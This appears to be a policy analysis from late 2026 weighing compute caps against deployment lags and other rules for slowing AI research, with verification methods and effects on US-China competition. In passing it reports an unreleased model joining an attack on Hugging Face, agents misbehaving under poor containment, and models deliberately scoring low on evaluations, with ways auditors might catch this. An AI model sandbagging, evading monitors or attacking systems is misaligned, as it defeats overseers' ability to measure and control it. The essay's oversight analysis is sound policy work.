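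On this view, the time to intervene is when the first AI starts work inside the company. The essay says in a footnote that, for models nearly or fully able to automate AI research, the best policy would be public release before internal research use. This is Brinton's rule, but proposed four months earlier and applied only to the most capable models. The essay also raises concerns about laws that make release slower or more expensive while barely affecting internal use. Its examples include the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires before release, and proposals to make companies liable for substantial harm.

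The essay grants that delaying the public release of models probably reduces misuse by criminals and terrorists in the short term. The medium-term effect is less clear, since public use teaches people about the risks and lets many more defenders prepare. In the long term, the essay expects delay to be harmful, though not with much confidence. The balance also depends on the kind of misuse. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a company can also more easily make a model refuse to help with them without hindering defenders.

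A company could keep its public models well behind its best ones, so that defenders with early access always have a head start. This would take discipline and cost a lot of money. If the public then suddenly got a much better model, perhaps because a competitor released one, society would be less prepared than if it had seen the steps in between. According to the essay, giving a few partners access doesn't solve this because it misses most of the benefits of public release.

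According to the essay, the biggest drawback of releasing models is plausibly that it helps other AI developers. Other companies can do research with a public model or train their own models on its output, which brings advanced AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage. The essay tentatively argues that the benefits outweigh this drawback and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

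By late November, opinion inside the companies had moved the other way. Parekh recounts that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their best models were too unsafe to release, and were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones at all. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would pause general release until its safeguards against misuse improved.

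The pause makes sense if the main danger is misuse, as in the bioweapon example, where the model helps people who ask for terrible things. If the danger comes from the model itself, a pause makes much less sense, because the public loses access while the model keeps working inside the company, on the systems where it could do the most damage. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI prototype took part, showed that outsiders aren't necessarily safe from a model they can't use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned of harm from internal use a year and a half earlier, and added that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable risk if someone might steal them.

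The attack doesn't show that a public-release condition would have helped. It happened during testing, which any version of the rule would have to allow, and one of the models involved had already been released. Better containment during tests would have addressed the problem more directly.

Combining the condition with Anthropic's pause would have a much larger effect than Brinton claims for his rule. If the company could not release its newest models, it could not use them for AI research either. Its researchers would be limited to Fable 5.2 or another public model, and the 186.3-point model would be available only for testing and perhaps for work unrelated to AI research. In practice, this would freeze deployment at the level of Anthropic's last release for as long as the pause lasted. People who want AI to slow down might welcome that. But for every extra week Anthropic delayed a release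 out of caution, it would lose a week of research with its best model, and it would have to decide under that pressure whether its misuse filters were good enough.

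## Which rule slows research more

A company can take a day or several months to release a model, so a public-release condition might slow research a lot or hardly at all. Compute caps and deployment lags have more predictable effects. Lifland and Dean compared the two on 24 November in a quickly written response to Hubinger's post.

Lifland and Dean tentatively conclude that caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. The main advantage of a cap is that it slows a company immediately, while lags and freezes have longer-term and structural benefits, presumably including the protection against sabotage that the AI Futures Project described in August. A company that obeys a cap can still put its newest and least understood model in charge of every experiment it runs.

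If politics were no obstacle, Lifland and Dean would adopt both rules. They consider the two so close that if one is significantly more feasible, people should push for that one. Of the possible lags, they prefer an internal one, which doesn't delay public release.

### Labour and compute

Dean and Larsen point out that any rule that slows AI development has to reduce one of its inputs or make companies use them less efficiently. A lag reduces labour and a cap reduces compute, so which rule slows research more depends on which input research is short of. A supplement to their proposal covers the differences between the two rules and how the same compute disclosures could help verify a lag.

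The model by Whitfill and colleagues treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, so a lag would slow nothing. At the opposite extreme, if labour were the only input, a cap on experiments would slow nothing. Experts disagree wildly about where the truth lies between these extremes, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some expect AI researchers to compress several years of progress into one through better software alone. Others expect a shortage of compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms, to prevent this.

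### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

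METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

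Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

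METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on the choice between caps and lags. Even without the redactions, the lack of a compute bottleneck at a company that keeps adding chips would be weak evidence of what happens when a regulator takes most of its research chips away.

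Cotra explains why doubling the pace of capabilities progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Capability depends on both software and training compute, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be roughly the square of the gain in software progress, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is that doubling the pace today would take a tenfold gain in labour, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

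If those figures are right, a lag has a lot of AI labour to take away.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that extra research chips explain part of the speed-up. If he is right, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half, which he says favours rules that restrict research compute.

His reply doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because most research compute goes to other things. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, Felipe Calero puts final training runs at about 10% of the total. A company could greatly expand its experiments while its training runs kept growing at the same rate.

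Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for research compute, but says his conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. Suppose a company's research becomes twice as fast. If its compute stayed the same, AI must have multiplied labour by about 3.5, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. If compute also doubled, labour only had to double. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% to AI, which is in line with Tadepalli's conclusion.

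The strictest possible lag is a ban on using AI in research. In the first case, a ban would undo the entire doubling. In the second, the company would keep its extra chips, and research would continue at 68% of its current speed (0.5^0.55 ≈ 0.68). So if Tadepalli is right, even a ban would achieve less today than you would expect from METR's 80%. A cap's effect isn't limited in this way, because a regulator can take away more compute than the company recently added.

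But AI's share of past acceleration doesn't by itself determine which rule would slow research more. If AI made the extra chips worth buying, one could fairly credit it with their contribution as well as its own, and a lag would also weaken the incentive to buy more chips. For choosing a rule, it is more useful to know how much research would slow if a regulator took away a given amount of labour or compute today.

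### A worked comparison

The formula gives a rough answer. Take Dean and Larsen's illustrative cap, which cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%. If labour stays the same, research runs at

(20/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

or 58% of its original speed. A lag that halves AI-assisted labour and leaves compute alone gives 0.5^0.55 ≈ 0.68, or 68%. With both rules, research runs at about 40% of its original speed. The halving is an invented input, so this doesn't show that caps are stronger than lags in general. To match this cap, a lag would have to reduce labour to about 38% of its original level.

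How long a lag must be to halve labour depends on how quickly AI's help has been growing. Two reports of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff give a rough idea of that growth. Cotra's twelvefold figure is from early November. An earlier figure, for Mythos, was fourfold, which Anthropic called consistent with its own experience. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes the fourfold figure to mean that AI helps technical staff as much as being able to work four hours, without AI, for every hour that passed. He thought so large a gain very unlikely.

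Anthropic's staff first got Mythos in late February, so based on these reports, AI's help tripled in about eight months. If growth was steady, it doubled about every five months, which gives the following speeds.

| Rule | Research speed compared with no rule |
|---|---|
| 14-day lag | 97% |
| 75-day lag | 83% |
| Five-month lag, which halves labour | 68% |
| Nine-month lag | 51% |
| Cap at 20% of compute | 58% |
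| Cap at 15% of compute | 51% |
| Five-month lag and 20% cap | 40% |

The figures for lags depend only on the ratio of the two reports. If staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, the figures don't change. If enthusiasm for the latest models inflated only the second report, lags would slow research less than the table indicates.

On these numbers, the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag and Dean and Larsen's 15% cap would slow research about equally, which fits the verdict that the two kinds of rule are close. The lags that currently look most feasible, Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14 days, are much weaker. Lifland and Dean's advice to push for the more feasible rule makes sense when the two rules are about equally strong. A 75-day lag would be a better goal than a 20% cap only if it were much easier to pass or likely to lead to a longer lag.

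### What the formula leaves out

The calculation for the cap assumes that labour stays the same, but AI researchers also run on chips that count towards the cap. If the company had to run fewer copies of its models and labour fell to 60% of its original level, research would run at 44% of its original speed instead of 58%. If labour fell as far as compute, the speed would drop to 30%. The true figure is probably between 30% and 58%, because the company would choose how to divide the remaining chips between experiments and AI researchers. A company under a lag could recover part of the lost labour by moving some of its chips from experiments to extra copies of the old model.

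The formula also assumes a particular answer to the question of how well labour and compute can replace each other. A more general version is

speed = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L and C are labour and compute as fractions of their original levels, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. With a very large negative ρ, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and whichever is scarcer sets the speed. The same cap and the same halving of labour then give:

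| How well labour and compute replace each other | Cap | Lag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 64% | 70% | 41% |
| As in Greenblatt's formula (ρ = 0) | 58% | 68% | 40% |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 49% | 65% | 39% |
| Not at all (fixed proportions) | 30% | 50% | 30% |

Combining the rules has nearly the same effect in each of the first three rows. In the last row, adding the lag to the cap has no further effect, because the researchers already have more ideas than they have chips to test.

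The table assumes that labour and compute start out in balance. As AI improves, labour could become plentiful while chips remain scarce. If one is a poor substitute for the other, removing some labour would then hardly slow research. This weakens the claim that lags have the better long-term effects. That claim holds only if research late in an intelligence explosion still depends heavily on how good the AI researchers are. It might, if better researchers choose much better experiments, but IFP found less clear evidence of improvement in choosing experiments.

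The formula also covers only software progress, whereas the growth model behind the tenfold-cut estimates includes the training chips that a cap takes away. With b = 1 and research slowed as in the worked comparison, the growth model gives a long-run slowdown of about 2.4-fold for the 20% cap but only about 1.2-fold for the halving of labour. The company under the lag keeps training on all its chips while it waits for better algorithms, which partly offsets the slower research.

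This also helps explain why a cap works immediately. On the first day, the company has less than a third of its previous chips for training. Under a lag, it has all its chips and the same software as the day before, and its models fall behind only as the missing improvements add up.

### When the extra time arrives

Calero bases his argument about when extra time helps most on what he calls a critical window, a range of capability in which preparation is especially useful but the models are not yet seriously dangerous. For misalignment, the window might come shortly before the dangerous capabilities appear, when researchers could experiment on systems much like the ones they worry about.

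Calero argues that a short pause before the window gains little. A six-month pause delays the window by up to six months but doesn't lengthen it, and might even shorten it. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so progress is faster than usual once the pause ends. If the company is still catching up when it reaches the window, it passes through more quickly than it would have without the pause. A useful slowdown therefore has to begin before the window and last until the company is through it.

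By this test, a cap that governments lifted after a year could be nearly worthless, unless they used the year to negotiate the more durable arrangement that Dean and Larsen want.

The toy model of lags shows how the extra time is distributed under rules that stay in force. Suppose AI does all the research and capability rises by the same factor in each of four stages, with progress twice as fast in each stage as in the one before. The table compares a cap that halves the speed of progress throughout with a six-month lag, ignoring the transitions between stages.

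| Stage | Length with no rule | Time added by the cap | Time added by the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months | 4.6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 3 months | 4.0 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |

The cap adds more time overall, 22.5 months compared with about 17 for the lag. But the lag adds more time to the last two stages, 7.5 months compared with 4.5. If the critical window is in those stages, the lag is better by Calero's test.

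Calero favours caps. He would set a hard cap on research compute, add a tax below it that rises with the amount a company uses, and limit individual training runs as a backstop. He wants regulators to be able to adjust these limits because nobody will know exactly when a critical window begins, and a company may pass through more than one. A cap that regulators tightened as research sped up would work more like a lag, but only if they noticed the acceleration in time.

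More time in the window isn't always good. Calero warns that thieves have longer to steal a model's weights, and dangerous capabilities have longer to spread to other developers. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the slowdown could do net harm. Preparation also has diminishing returns, so at some point it would be better to let capabilities advance and then slow down again at a higher level. Both rules have these problems, but they are worse for a lag because more of its extra time comes when the company's models are most capable.

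METR's findings make it less important whether a rule adds time early or late. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that is roughly right, some of the slow early stages are already over, and much of the time added by a cap starting in January 2027 would also fall within the critical window. The cap would then have a strong advantage because it takes effect immediately, while a lag would have only a few months to build up its effect.

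## How each rule could be verified

The comparison between caps and lags assumes that companies follow the rules. A 15% cap slows research as much as predicted only if capabilities research takes no more than 15% of compute, and a company under competitive pressure would like to report 15% while using more. Compute is fairly easy to count, though. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could check now or in the near future.

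The main proposal for checking compliance is verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a regular, independently audited report of how a company divides its computing power among uses.

### From a log entry to a published report

Dean and Larsen illustrate the process with a sample log. One entry is a research job belonging to a user called rlopez. It used 12,400 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's GB200 chips, a program called evals.py and a dataset called rl-envs-v2. The names suggest that rlopez was testing a model on the kind of practice tasks that companies also use for training.

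The company would log all its workloads. For a research job, the log would show when it ran, which AI agent started it (if one did) and which other jobs and agents it started, so an auditor could trace a training run back to the agent that launched it. For customer use, the company would log the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it has agreed to retain no data from that customer, which would leave the auditor with much less evidence.

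Next, the company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100, an older Nvidia chip. If a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s (an invented ratio), rlopez's job took 31,000 H100-hours. Choosing the ratio takes some judgement, because a new chip's advantage over an old one varies with the task. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

AI classifiers and people then decide whether each job was capabilities research. If rlopez was only checking whether a finished model deceives its users, the job probably doesn't count, but it does count if the team used the scores to choose training tasks for the next model. The log entry alone doesn't show how the team will use the scores, and the team may not decide until months later, so some classifications would need correcting after publication.

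The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that aren't yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example this is 7%, nearly half of what a 15% cap allows for capabilities research, so an auditor would have to confirm that those chips were idle.

Every two weeks, the company would publish the resulting breakdown, its methods and conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fraction f of that compute is in the wrong category, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects is a misclassified one is

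1 − (1 − f)^30

The chance that the sample includes misclassified compute is 96% if a tenth of the compute is misclassified and 45% if a fiftieth is. At a large company, the sample would almost certainly miss a single job like rlopez's, but that job would make almost no difference to the total. The sample is good at exposing a large error, provided the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise one.

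Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect many chief executives and boards would then investigate their own companies to make sure they weren't signing something false.

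### What a 6% error would mean

Executives might still lie, or employees might hide work from them. Dean and Larsen also worry that once a number matters, people tend to resolve doubtful cases in whatever way improves it. Without anyone lying outright, staff could classify mixed projects in the company's favor or come to rely on outside compute that the company doesn't count. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report include an explicit denial of both practices, which would at least make them harder to drift into.

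They don't think the basic process is robust enough to verify a real slowdown, when companies would have much more reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6% even during a real slowdown. Their summary of this claim doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a lot for a 15% cap.

If it is 6% of the reported capabilities compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 15.9%. In the growth model used earlier for compute cuts, the slowdown would fall from about 3.3-fold to 3.1-fold. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the true share might be 21%. The company would then have 40% more compute for capabilities research than the cap allows, and the slowdown would fall to about 2.5-fold. The second reading seems more likely because the disclosure breaks down total compute.

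Even on that reading, a 15% cap would slow research a lot. To be sure that companies stayed under 15%, a regulator could require them to report no more than 9%, but honest companies would then lose compute because of what dishonest ones might do. An error of six percentage points would matter more under a very tight cap. The AI Futures Project's August minimums left only 5% for capabilities research, and an error that size would more than double it.

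Honest mistakes would partly cancel out over 26 reports a year, but deliberate misreporting wouldn't, because a company that wants more research compute has no reason to overstate how much it uses.

### Why a lag needs compute records too

On 10 November, Lifland argued that a lag would not avoid most of this work, although it might seem to require only that an auditor know which models the researchers use. He argued that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research depends on VCAD. Auditors have to establish that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute doing something else. Without the second check, a company could comply on the chips its auditors know about and do the prohibited work elsewhere.

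For a lag on internal deployment, Lifland lists several things to verify:

- None of the company's internal workloads runs a restricted model.
- Work that the company labels as customer use really is customer use.
- AI research done by publicly available models, its own or a competitor's, isn't finding its way back into the company.
- The auditors have accounted for all the compute.

The third check is especially important under an internal-only lag, because customers then have newer models than the company's researchers do. Rules about safeguards have a similar problem. If a regulator requires companies to monitor their AI agents, auditors still need to know that no agents are running unmonitored on chips outside the auditors' view. Lifland adds that such rules usually rely on some restriction, such as a halt to training, if a company fails to meet them, and that auditors must be able to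 verify this restriction too.

Lifland argues convincingly that auditors need a full inventory of compute, but some rules may not need the whole disclosure. An auditor checking Wang's rule, which covers all internal use except safety testing, has to know which model each internal workload runs and whether that workload is a safety test, but not whether non-capabilities research got 4% of compute or 11%. Lifland considers publishing the figures desirable but not strictly necessary.

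A small amount of hidden compute also matters more for some rules than for others. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user cites Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations to train, and worries that chips outside an international agreement might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that the statement covers most of the models, so the strongest may have taken more.

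An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 29,000 of them would need about 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. A company with a million such chips would be using 3% of its compute, which is smaller than a 6% error in the total. An extra 3% for research would weaken a cap only a little, but one hidden training run could defeat a rule against training models beyond a certain level. For a lag, the harm would depend on how much research the company could do with a restricted model on so few chips.

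### Are model fingerprints enough?

If a company files a checkpoint's hash, or fingerprint, on 1 March, as Wang proposes, the auditor knows that those weights existed by then. The company doesn't have to reveal the weights when it files. The auditor can later recompute the hash from the weights and confirm that they haven't changed, so the company can't pass off a model it finished in June as one from March.

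This solves the problem of dates, but a hash doesn't show where a model is running or what it is working on, and the auditor can't use it to discover a checkpoint that the company never filed. Fingerprints are therefore not enough on their own, even for a lag based purely on age. They would work much better with a complete log of internal workloads, because the auditor could look up every model in the log and flag any that hadn't finished its wait.

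The auditor would also want evidence that the model named in the log is the one that ran. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, mentions two possible methods. In sampled recomputation, an auditor would rerun a random sample of the recorded work with the declared model and compare the results. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company would prove mathematically that it had performed the computation it claimed, without revealing the weights. Lui notes that both need to be combined with a way to account for undeclared computation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates a physical check based on the electric current supplied to the chips.

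*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, combines several such ideas into a design for rival states. Devices in a data centre record the traffic between machines and give the other side only hashes of it. The other side can then pick a random sample, and the owner must submit the original records to a secure system that reveals only what the two sides agreed in advance. According to the draft, totals such as the share of compute spent on training would probably not be enough to catch secret AI development, so it calls for evidence about every workload. A mismatch could be a hardware fault rather than cheating, so the two sides would need to agree on how to investigate one.

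*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says these tools aren't ready to deploy, though its author admits to not being an expert. That is a serious obstacle to a treaty but a smaller one to a law within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. If the penalties were harsh, it thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might even be enough to verify how a company allocates its compute. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain, so heavy penalties can make up for patchy detection.

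### Judging research and capability

Even with complete records, auditors would have to make difficult judgements, such as how to classify research that improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen count all such research as capabilities research, but they think the exact boundary matters less than preventing a company from greatly improving its models with compute it has classified as non-capabilities.

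It would therefore be more useful for auditors to ask how much the company's models would gain from the results. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested having auditors estimate this for safety research and adjusting the required amount of safety compute accordingly. The estimate would be difficult, especially since the company would understand the research better than its auditors. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns more generally that without a standard method, it is unclear which activities to count and how to report them.

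Auditors would also have to compare models' capabilities to verify a freeze, a capability-based lag like the one Lifland and Dean describe, or the waiting periods of Wang and Amodei. A small error in that comparison can matter a lot. The 2.3-point difference between the scores of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, represents about a month of recent progress. An error of one month is tolerable under a nine-month lag, but it is twice as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. A model's capabilities also depend on its tools and on how much compute it uses for each task, so regulators enforcing a freeze might have to test the same weights repeatedly.

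The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect a model that was deliberately scoring low. They could train it further on AI research tasks to see what it could really do, and have AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that the company had taught the model to do badly. Private benchmarks would also help, since a company can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen.

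### Checking public release and assessed risk

Anyone can see when a product launches, so some of the evidence for a public-release condition is already public. The auditor would compare the weights that customers use with those in the research logs, and check whether the price and restrictions allow real public access. Under Patel's version, the auditor also has to count 90 days of public use, and the law would need to specify whether the count continues while a model is offline, as Fable 5 was in June.

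Brinton's rule covers internal research generally, so an auditor could mostly avoid separating safety research from capabilities research. Patel's covers only the building of a successor, so an auditor would have to make that distinction. Verifying either rule would require complete records of internal use, for the reasons Lifland gives.

Risk-based blocking requires the most work from auditors. Before deployment, they would need to examine a model's behaviour, its safeguards and how the company plans to use it. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several independent assessors the same access as employees and averaging their estimates of the risk over a set future period, weighted the same way for every company. If a model were blocked, auditors would still have to check that staff were only testing it. This is easier than judging the risk, because they would be looking for one known set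 of model weights.

The assessors' methods may not be good enough yet. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors also need money and independence. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for them. California has passed a law, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028, but Dean and Larsen's cap would start in January 2027.

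| Rule | Quantity to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Share of total compute spent on capabilities research | Separating capabilities research from safety research |
| Deployment lag | Age or relative capability of each model used for AI research | Finding restricted models on undeclared compute |
| Deployment freeze | Capability of each model used for AI research | Measuring capability when companies gain from low scores |
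| Public-release condition | Whether the public has the same model, and for how long | Deciding whether a restricted public version counts |
| Risk-based blocking | A model's assessed risk, and any use of it while blocked | Agreeing on what evidence shows that the risk is low |

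## What slowing costs, and whether rivals would overtake

Auditors and compute logs would cost AI companies some money, but the slowdown itself would cost much more. Who pays depends on the rule.

### Customers, shareholders and smaller companies

A compute cap moves chips from research to customers, whose share of compute rises from 19% to 51% in Dean and Larsen's example. Companies could raise usage limits, lower prices or let their models work longer on each task. But customers would have to wait longer for better models.

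Gan's economic model offers a way to compare these effects. In it, the value of customer services is the square root of model quality times compute, and quality rises tenfold over 18 months. The extra compute then makes services worth about 64% more on the first day. If customers can use all of it, they stay better off until their models are nearly eight months behind schedule.

Under a uniform six-month lag, everything customers can buy is six months older, and they get nothing in return because the chips stay in research. At the same rate of improvement, this makes services worth about a third less, even before slower research delays the models further. An internal-only lag spares customers the six-month wait, but they still get no extra chips. Risk-based blocking mainly burdens whichever company fails an assessment.

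Shareholders might gain from a cap at first, because compute moved from experiments to customers would bring in revenue. But Anthropic hasn't chosen to make that shift on its own. In its registration statement, which Gan quotes, Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, yet it describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic values compute for research more than the revenue it would earn from customers. Some of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, so a cap on all companies would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders less than if Anthropic made the same cut alone.

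Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh, so investors apparently weren't alarmed. But a two-week wait costs the company so little that the rise is a poor guide to how investors would react to it losing two-thirds of its research compute.

Percentage rules could be hard on smaller companies. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. A start-up with a promising model but few customers couldn't do that, and would have to leave chips idle or rent them out. Dean and Larsen include an appendix on limiting their rules to frontier companies. An exemption for other companies would need a ceiling on capability, or investors could move money and researchers into exempt companies until one caught up.

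### Whether China would overtake

A country that slows down alone risks being overtaken, just as a company does. American rules bind American companies, and Chinese companies could use the time to overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at six to nine months. Dean and Larsen expect a 15% cap to delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which is longer than either estimate.

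The AI Futures Project argues that much of China's progress depends on America's, so the delay can't simply be subtracted from the lead. Chinese companies train their own models on the output of American ones (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped completely.

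The project also argues that racing could leave the US with almost no lead. American companies are far from being able to keep out state hackers, so China might get superhuman AI right after they do. If the companies slowed their capabilities research and hurried to improve their security, the US might have a larger lead when it mattered most. This depends on the companies improving their security, which neither a compute cap nor a lag would require them to do.

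The rules also differ in how much rivals could copy. Under a cap or an internal-only lag, companies can keep selling their newest models, so rivals can keep distilling them. A uniform lag withholds each model for months, although thieves could still steal the weights from the company's servers. Brinton thinks his public-release rule would preserve the US lead, but it would also put every model used for American research within reach of Chinese customers.

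### The compute advantage

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks whether the US is in a strong enough position to do it. Parrack concludes that it probably is, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research.

More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore match its rival's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

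Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If the US and China had equally good AI, the US could still deploy about nine times as much of it, including several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, where China's total compute is 1 unit).

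Parrack adds that pacing might not slow progress much overall, since racing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. This argument is more speculative. Many of those problems came from poor containment, and a company under a cap could contain its agents just as badly.

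Parrack's figures suggest roughly how much the US could slow down without soon losing its lead. Dean and Larsen's 20% cap divides capabilities compute by 3.3, which nearly cancels the American company's 3.5-fold advantage. If the Chinese company also spends two-thirds of its compute on capabilities research, the two companies would do research at about the same speed. Under a 15% cap, the American company would be about a tenth slower. A six-month lead would then take more than four years to disappear if neither side accelerated or copied the other.

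A nine-month lag, which by the earlier estimate halves the speed of research, would use up the whole 1.9-fold advantage. If China is only four to eight months behind, the lag would also mean that Chinese researchers had better models than American researchers were allowed to use. Amodei's lag of 60 to 90 days would avoid the second problem.

These figures also support the argument about copying. If American companies do research almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing quickly. It is still a matter of months, which suggests that Chinese companies are making up much of the difference by copying, although the compute gap may be too recent to have had its full effect.

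The size of the gap is uncertain. Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* earlier estimated ten to one and growing. At seven to one, a single American company's advantage would shrink from 3.5-fold to about 2.7-fold, and a 20% cap would leave it with less research compute than its Chinese counterpart.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while the US can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company. It judges that China could match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly several times as many, but that a frontier model might need millions by 2030.

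If the leading American company had a quarter of American compute (an invented figure), it would have 2.25 times as much as a project that pooled all of China's. If both normally spent two-thirds of their compute on capabilities research, a 20% cap would leave the American company with about two-thirds as much research compute as the Chinese project. The possibility of pooling is therefore a serious objection to a cap as tight as Dean and Larsen's, though China would have to take chips from its other companies and their customers.

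Another danger is that export controls might fail while the US is going slowly. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that depend on these controls. In one, the US tightens them, disrupts distillation and keeps its compute advantage. In the other, it leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up to the frontier. A slowdown that relies on the compute advantage therefore makes export controls more important.

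The US might also lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project expects that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But American officials would need to know how good China's unreleased models were, and they have trouble learning this even about American ones. American companies would also be accelerating with their most capable models, when the project most wants them to go slowly. The project acknowledges that pacing early could use up some of the lead and leave less room to slow down later, unless the companies used the time to make their models harder to steal.

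### One year or many

Amodei wants to slow down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

Lifland expects that to take many years of slowdown. He points out that the US lead over China is much shorter, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

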